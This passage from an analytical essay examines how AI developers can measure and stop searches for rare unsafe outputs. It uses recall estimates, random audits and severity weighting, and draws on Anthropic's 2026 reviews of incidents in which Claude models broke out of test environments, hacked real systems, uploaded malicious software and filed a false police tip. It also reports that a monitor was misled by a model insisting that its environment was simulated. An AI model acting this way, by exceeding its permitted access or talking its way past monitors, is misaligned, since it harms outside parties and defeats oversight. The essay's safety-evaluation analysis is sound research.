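The recall estimate uses predicted probabilities in the numerator, even though the number of relevant items found is known, because an error that affects all the scores equally cancels out. A more cautious version stops the review only when the lower end of an approximate confidence interval for recall reaches the target. In the reported tests, these rules hit a range of recall targets accurately and substantially reduced the cost of review.

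The method assumes calibrated probabilities, and when unsafe outputs are rare, small calibration errors can change the estimate greatly. Suppose the probabilities of the 2,000 outputs raters have read add up to 20. If the unread outputs have an average probability of 0.018%, the estimated recall is 10%, which is correct. If the average is 0.001%, the estimate is 67%, and if it is 0.1%, the estimate is 2%. These averages differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the calibration errors of published safety classifiers. A developer could use the formula to compare one week's search with the next, but it would not be a sound basis for telling anyone how many unsafe outputs remain.

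### Stopping when the decision is clear

Two papers from the University of Sheffield replace the recall target with the question of whether reviewers have read enough to make the decision the review is for. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) consider reviews of medical tests, where the reader wants to know whether a test detects at least 75% of cases, or whether its false-positive rate is below 10%. Their *Confidence Boundary* rule updates the combined estimate after each relevant study and stops the review when the 95% confidence interval no longer includes the threshold.

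They tried it on 135 such questions and compared its answers with those from all the available studies. The table includes one version of the knee method.

| Question | Rule | Same answer as the full evidence | Documents left unread | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Confidence Boundary | 97.0% | 85% | 31% |
| False-positive rate | Knee | 99.3% | 75% | 91% |
| Cases detected | Confidence Boundary | 92.6% | 74% | 42% |
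| Cases detected | Knee | 98.1% | 75% | 91% |

The low recall did surprisingly little harm to the answers, but Fletcher and Stevenson's rule was not consistently better than the knee method. On the first question, it saved more reading but gave a few more wrong answers. On the second, the knee method gave more right answers for about the same amount of reading. Fletcher and Stevenson's rule was better at detecting when the evidence couldn't support a confident answer, and in those cases it continued the review.

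Their other paper, *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), adds the cost of reading. Reviewers continue only while

chance that the next document bears on the decision × value of knowing the truth > cost of reading it

The value of knowing the truth is the average gain from making the right decision instead of the one that looks best on present evidence. It falls to zero as we become certain which decision is right.

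The main test simulated advice on 1,000 patent applications. For half of them, an earlier document should have ruled out the application. In one setting, the simplest version of the rule required reading 3.4 documents per application and led to the right decision 89% of the time. Lewis and colleagues' certification method required reading 2,148 and always led to the right decision.

Fletcher and Stevenson's judgment that certification is irrational here follows from the values they assigned. A right decision was worth 0.1 or 0.4, and reading each document carried a penalty of 0.001, so the penalty for reading 2,148 documents exceeded the value of any decision. If the reading penalty had been a hundredth as large, the two methods would have performed about equally. All of the rule's mistakes were overlooked earlier documents, which were penalized a quarter as heavily as wrongly abandoning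 an application. A safety team would probably want the heavier penalty to be for overlooking an unsafe output.

Both papers deal with reviews that end in one yes-or-no decision. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a model, for example, might stop reviewing after finding a few clear failures. The rules are much less useful to a team that must act on each unsafe output separately, because after finding one it still has to find the others.

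### How many labels to reserve

A developer with a fixed budget already knows when the search will end, but still has to decide how many labels to reserve for a random audit sample. The table compares three ways to divide 2,000 labels in the million-output pool, assuming that 1% of the outputs chosen by the ranker are unsafe. The last three columns give the chance that the audit includes at least one example of a kind of harm that the ranker misses completely, depending on how common that harm is.

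| Random audit labels | Unsafe outputs the ranker finds | Upper bound on misses if the audit finds none | Kind at 0.5% of the pool | Kind at 0.1% | Kind at 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 998,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 15 | about 6,000 | 92% | 39% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 0 | about 1,500 | over 99% | 86% | 33% |

Using every review for the audit makes little sense here, because it gives up all 20 unsafe outputs the ranker would have found and still can't rule out 1,500 unsafe outputs. Reserving no reviews for the audit finds the most unsafe outputs, but then there is no way to distinguish a ranker that missed 5,000 unsafe outputs of one kind from one that missed none.

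Although too small to measure recall at this prevalence, an audit of 500 outputs can catch a large blind spot, and that may well be worth giving up five finds. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the ranker is overlooking a kind of harm that makes up 0.5% of the pool, or 5,000 outputs. If it is, the audit has a 92% chance of revealing the problem. Given the 1% chance that the blind spot exists, the audit brings an average of 46 unsafe outputs within reach of a later search. If the developer is confident that no blind spot is close to that large, a smaller audit would do. The first labels lower the upper bound on missed unsafe outputs the most. After 100 clean labels, it falls from 998,000 to about 30,000, and after 300 it is about 10,000.

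*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) also recommends some random selection, though for a different kind of audit. It proposes that auditors question staff at AI companies to check that they understand the research AI systems do for them. Auditors could choose most cases by importance or warning signs, but would choose the rest at random, or by stratified sampling across the organisation, so that trends are meaningful. They could not skip cases in this second group.

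The advice is easier to follow for common failures. By their figures, if staff would fail 25% of audits, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. At a 5% failure rate, the same chance requires 90 audits, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that auditors must then rely more on warning signs. At 0.02%, it would require about 23,000.

In live monitoring, developers can combine random labels from successive batches. A developer who reserves 500 from each batch of 2,000 has 15,000 after 30 batches, enough for a 95% chance of including at least one unsafe output at a prevalence of 0.02%. The combined sample describes the average over the whole period, so a failure that began with last week's model update could go unnoticed. The developer should also decide beforehand when to analyse the sample, because repeated checks make the result less reliable, as they do in a recall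 test.

A language model could make a much larger audit practical. Suppose it screens 70,000 random outputs and flags 1% of the safe ones, leaving people about 700 flags to check. The sample should contain about 14 unsafe outputs. If the model and the raters together detect half of them, and second opinions remove the false alarms, the audit confirms seven. Dividing seven by the 50% detection rate and by the 7% of the pool that was sampled gives an estimate of 200 unsafe outputs in the pool, with a standard error of about 75. Having people read 700 random outputs without the model would be far less informative, because those outputs would probably all be safe.

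But the estimate depends on the 50% detection rate, which the developer can measure only on unsafe outputs someone has already recognised. If the model detects half of the familiar kinds and almost none of the unfamiliar ones, the audit will count the familiar kinds correctly and leave out the rest. Some of the random labels should therefore go to outputs the model called safe.

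## Whether recall is the right objective for rare unsafe outputs

When unsafe outputs make up 0.02% of a pool, certifying even 80% recall requires labeling about 70,000 randomly sampled outputs, so a developer should be sure that recall is worth pursuing. Lawyers have good reasons to want nearly every relevant document, but those reasons assume that the collection is complete, relevance has a settled yes-or-no definition, relevant documents are equally valuable, the review ends once people have read them, and effort can grow with their number. Each of these assumptions fits AI outputs less well, though some fit much worse than others.

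### A search that left out an incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had done anything similar, a review it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the tests concerned, Claude had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

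The review covered 141,006 runs. Within a day, Anthropic had found six in which Claude broke into real systems. Claude attacked the same company in four of the six, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

Anthropic initially missed a fourth incident because, to save time, it had relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that the company found this batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test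 prevented this. It then reached the internet, gained administrator access to an outsider's system and read one person's private information, stopping only when its computing budget ran out.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. It passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
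2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The first review found every known incident in the 141,006 runs it covered, so its recall would have looked perfect. Recall drops to 75% of incidents, or 86% of runs (six of seven), once we include the fourth incident, the January break-in. That incident was outside the first pool, so staff would have missed it even if they had read all 141,006 transcripts.

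Any other measure would have had the same blind spot as recall, because outputs missing from the pool can't be scored. Lawyers face the same problem when they lose documents before a review starts. The remedy is to check separately whether the pool is complete, which a developer can partly do by comparing two independent lists. Suppose one team lists batches of test runs from the evaluation database and finds 90, while another works from computing bills and finds 80, with 72 on both lists. The first team found 72 of the second team's 80, or 90%, so its 90 batches are probably about 90% of the total, which would be about 100. The two lists together contain 98 batches, which leaves about two that neither team found. The estimate is too low if batches missing from one list tend to be missing from the other.

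I would be wrong to treat 481 million transcripts as everything, too.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. METR (2026) ran an initial scan of its own evaluations and had no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. The relevant records are therefore spread across several organisations, and none of them can search all the records. A developer can also overlook whole systems of its own. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's February risk report had not considered the company's human feedback platforms, and Anthropic later raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

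Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the wider search worked. A search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

### Outputs of unequal harm

Recall gives a rude reply and a working cyberattack the same credit. *Severity-weighted recall* gives each unsafe output a weight for the harm it does:

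severity-weighted recall = total weight of the unsafe outputs found / total weight of all unsafe outputs in the pool

Suppose a pool contains 190 mild unsafe outputs with a weight of 1 and 10 severe ones with a weight of 100. The total weight is 190 + 1,000 = 1,190. Two search methods give these results:

| Method | Mild outputs found | Severe outputs found | Recall | Severity-weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
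| A | 170 | 0 | 85% | 14% |
| B | 60 | 8 | 34% | 72% |

Method A has far higher recall than Method B but scores far worse when outputs are weighted by severity. The weight of 100 is arbitrary, but B scores higher at any weight above about 14.

Agreeing on which outputs are severe can be harder. In July, Anthropic judged that the four runs against one company had the most serious impact, because Claude had reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. By September, Anthropic was most concerned about a different incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The model had gone to great lengths to upload it and had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. A team repairing damage would probably use the July ranking, while a team trying to fix the model would use the September one.

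A defender of total recall can answer that the definition of a relevant output should include severity. If only severe outputs count as relevant, method A's recall is 0% and method B's is 80%, with no need for weights. Document review offers some encouragement, since the TREC baseline had slightly higher recall for key documents than for relevant documents overall, although it had no information about which ones were key.

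This answer works only if the ranker can detect severity before a person reads the output. Anthropic tested an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, on the first three incidents. It flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack, but only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which swayed the monitor. When Anthropic hid this reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of them.

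It may help to score severity from an agent's actions and leave out its own account of them. Outputs that a model has deliberately made to look safe would be even harder to rank, whichever objective the developer chose.

Severity weights also make a search more sensitive to errors in the ranker's probabilities. With the weights above, an output with a 2% chance of being severe (an expected weight of 2) outranks one with a 90% chance of being mild (0.9). But if the true chance of the first being severe is 0.5%, its expected weight is only 0.5 and it should rank second. A developer who doesn't trust such small probabilities could instead set aside part of the budget for a separate search for severe outputs.

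### Copies and new kinds

Total recall counts the hundredth example of a known failure as much as the first example of a failure nobody has seen before, even though developers usually learn little from the hundredth.

Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's training shows how much the two can differ. A classifier flagged episodes in which the model recognised a rule, justified breaking it and then broke it. Anthropic sorted these episodes into eight kinds. In the most common kind, which made up 42.1% of episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check. The five most common kinds made up 99.4%. The argument that "this isn't real", which resembles the reasoning in the PyPI incident, made up 0.5%.

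A search that found every episode of the five common kinds and nothing else would have a recall of over 99%, but it would miss three of the eight kinds, including the one that turned out to matter most. A random sample would help here because the "this isn't real" kind, at 0.5% of flagged episodes, is common enough that a sample of 600 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

Searches that aim for the highest count can make the imbalance worse. Nguyen and Garnett show this in a toy problem where the targets lie at the centre and four corners of a square. ENS, the planning method that treats all targets alike, found many targets but took too many from the centre, where they were most common and easiest to identify. Nguyen and Garnett also cite drug discovery, where screening for the highest hit rate tends to produce very similar compounds that are less useful later on.

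In Cormack and Grossman's simulations, CAL achieved high recall on each facet, both explicit and implicit, which is evidence on the other side. In *Is there something I'm missing?*, Roitblat (2020) argues that lawyers want the information in a collection, and that a search can miss many documents without missing any of their topics.

Roitblat tested this on 1,676 social media posts that contained microaggressions (remarks that express prejudice against a marginalised group), mixed with 2,000 other posts. A statistical method sorted the 1,676 into 100 topics by the words they used. Roitblat then simulated CAL and stopped it at 81.3% recall. The posts it had found covered all 100 topics, so the posts it had missed, which covered 92, added no new ones.

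That is a good reply for a lawyer who can reach 80% recall. It is much weaker for a developer whose budget allows 10%. If a search finds a share *q* of the unsafe outputs, and its misses are random, the chance that it finds at least one of the *k* outputs of a given kind is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

| Outputs of that kind in the pool | Chance of at least one find at 10% recall | At 81% recall |
|---|---|---|
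| 1 | 10% | 81% |
| 3 | 27% | 99% |
| 10 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

A search with 81% recall would almost certainly find something from every topic with more than a few posts, unless its misses were concentrated in one of those topics. Roitblat's result suggests that they weren't. At 10% recall, a search would often miss rare kinds entirely even if its misses were random, and CAL's early finds are far from random because they resemble the seed.

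Two other features of Roitblat's test made it easier than a search for unsafe outputs. Nearly half of the posts were relevant. All the topics also came from posts that people had already identified as microaggressions, so the test couldn't include a topic that nobody had recognised.

The facet result has a similar limit, because CAL may miss a failure that shares little with any seed, and nobody can write a seed for a situation they haven't thought of. For example, before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

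Copies still have some value. In Anthropic's four Opus 4.7 runs, the model attacked the same company in the same test and eventually recognised each time that the system was real, but it reasoned in only two of the runs that the company must be part of the exercise. Someone who read just one run could have misunderstood why the model carried on. It seems reasonable to read several examples of each known kind, then move most of the budget elsewhere.

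### Failures that a developer can reproduce

A developer can run a model on the same task as often as it likes, whereas a lawyer searching the emails a company sent in 2019 has a fixed set. In an Anthropic test that recreated parts of the cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, engaged in such behaviour roughly 30% of the time.

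If a model takes a harmful action in 30% of runs, nine runs give a 96% chance of at least one harmful action, and 1,000 runs would produce about 300. The developer needs to know this rate and whether it falls after the model is changed. The share of harmful actions found is not a useful measure, because the total depends on how many times the developer runs the test.

Rerunning a model can also show that a single transcript is misleading. In one of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points within the transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, and Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky. A rater who saw only the original transcript might reasonably have labelled the model as one that stops when it should.

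Still, reproducing failures can't replace searching for them. A developer has to find or imagine a failure before building a test that triggers it. Anthropic's wider search covered 481 million transcripts, including seven runs with break-ins, or about one in 69 million, so rerunning random tasks would almost never have produced another. Simulated runs may also differ from real ones. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what their 30% rate implies for the real world.

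A model's original outputs also have consequences that later copies lack. Rerunning an attack a thousand times in a simulation harms no one new, and it doesn't identify the people harmed by the original attack.

### Changing definitions of unsafe

Recall can only be measured against a fixed set of unsafe outputs. In practice the set changes, partly because reviewers learn from what they find. In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what people intend. In September, after a closer analysis, it called the behaviour misaligned. A rater looking for misalignment might therefore have labelled the same transcript "no" in July and "yes" in September.

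The line for severity matters just as much. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four more kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

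Anthropic considers these significantly less severe than the break-ins and found that they had minimal real-world impact. They are compatible with the September finding of no other cases "of similar or worse severity", which did not rule out less severe ones.

Changing the definition of unsafe can lower recall sharply even if raters have made no new mistakes. Suppose a pool contains 200 unsafe outputs and raters have found 150 of them, a recall of 75%. The developer then widens its policy so that another 300 outputs count as unsafe, including 30 that raters had already read and labelled safe. Recall falls to 150/500, or 30%, and rises to 36% once someone corrects the 30 old labels. Until then, those labels also train the ranker to give similar outputs low scores.

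Lawyers change their minds about relevance too, and they still find recall useful. A developer can report recall for one dated version of its policy and recalculate it when the policy changes. This is much easier if raters record what happened as well as their verdict. If a rater recorded that an agent submitted a form without permission, the developer can apply a new rule about forms without having anyone reread the transcript. The developer would still need to search the unread outputs again, because the ranker had ranked them under the old policy.

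### Other things to aim for

The objections point to several other objectives, each of which suits a different task.

| Objective | What it measures | Task it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of all unsafe outputs that the review finds | Establishing the full extent of a known failure |
| Severity-weighted recall | Share of the total harm weight that the review finds | Deciding what to read first when harms differ greatly and the ranker can recognise them |
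| Distinct kinds found | Number of different failures with at least one example | Exploring a new model and deciding what to fix |
| Chance of at least one catch | Probability of finding a failure at least once, if it is there | Deciding whether to release or withdraw a model |
| Classifier quality | Accuracy on new outputs, such as the share of unsafe ones caught at a fixed false-positive rate | Training a filter |
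| Harm averted | Harm that people prevent by acting on what they find | Live monitoring |

The number of distinct kinds is easy to inflate, because someone has to decide where one kind ends and the next begins. Counting kinds also gives a trivial new kind as much credit as a dangerous one. Nguyen and Garnett's method with diminishing returns can address the second problem, because it lets each class have its own reward function. A developer could make the reward for a dangerous class rise a hundred times as fast as the reward for a mild one, while still giving less for each additional output in the same class.

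One clear case of a serious failure may be enough to settle a release decision. If a pool contains 50 similar cases and each has an independent 10% chance of reaching a rater, the chance of catching at least one is 99.5%, as in the table above. Raising recall from 10% to 80% would take far more labels and probably not change the decision. However, the cases may be so alike that the ranker misses all 50. A random audit can help only if the failure is common enough to appear in the audited sample.

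When the goal is to train a good classifier or avert harm, the work doesn't end once people have read the unsafe outputs. A classifier has to work on future outputs, so its training labels should include harmless cases, even though finding them doesn't increase recall. The amount of harm averted depends on what people do after they find an unsafe output, and how soon they do it.

Suppose each unsafe run by an agent does its harm evenly over 24 hours. A monthly review that finds 90% of these runs (90% recall) prevents none of that harm. A live monitor that catches 40% of the runs (40% recall) and stops each one an hour after it starts prevents about 38% of the harm.

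The incidents at Anthropic show why speed matters. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 struggled for a long time to register an account and published its package roughly three-quarters of the way through its run, so a monitor that recognised the plan early would have had plenty of time to intervene. Once the package was public, 15 outside systems installed it within an hour. The review in July came too late to prevent the damage, though it could help to repair it.

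A smaller case involved the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The incident became public in October. Finding the tip the same day would have been much more useful than finding it weeks later, because someone could have warned the police before they acted on it.

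Sometimes the best way to avert harm is to stop searching for cases and remove the cause. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent many future incidents, but it would not improve recall because it finds no past ones.

### When the full extent matters

Recall fits best when a developer knows that a failure has happened and owes something to everyone the failure affected. When Anthropic contacted the three organisations from its first review, it reached two at first and the third later. The first two had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic could not have contacted the outsider whose system Claude entered in January before August, because it hadn't found the transcript.

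Most of the objections to recall are weaker in this case. Notifying three organisations doesn't help a fourth, so further finds don't become less valuable. Simulated copies are irrelevant, and the definition is fairly clear because it depends on whether Claude entered someone's system without permission. Severity still affects whom to contact first, but even a victim of a minor break-in may need to change passwords.

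The natural unit for measuring recall is then the affected organisation. Four of the seven runs attacked one company, so recall by run would count that company four times. Missing one of those four runs would still matter, because the company's staff might not know everything Claude had taken. But missing the only run against another organisation would leave it unaware that anything had happened.

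A developer can also expand its review in a case like this. Anthropic went from reviewing 141,006 transcripts to 481 million, about 3,400 times as many, which was possible because software and Claude did most of the reading. A failure that affects few organisations also leaves few confirmed cases for people to examine. If the failure were common, there would be many more cases, and a developer might have to notify everyone who could have been affected instead of confirming each one.

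Random sampling still can't show that the first stage missed few break-ins when they are this rare. If people read 10,000 random transcripts from the roughly 472 million that the first stage set aside, and all were clean, up to about 140,000 break-ins could remain. Confidence that few were missed has to come from how break-ins work. An agent can't break into an outside system without contacting it, so almost every transcript of a break-in should contain some kind of address for the first stage to detect.

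The second stage is easier to test. A developer could hide 59 varied transcripts of simulated break-ins among the 9.2 million and count how many of them Claude flags. If it flags all 59, the developer can be 95% confident that this stage catches at least 95% of break-ins like the planted ones.
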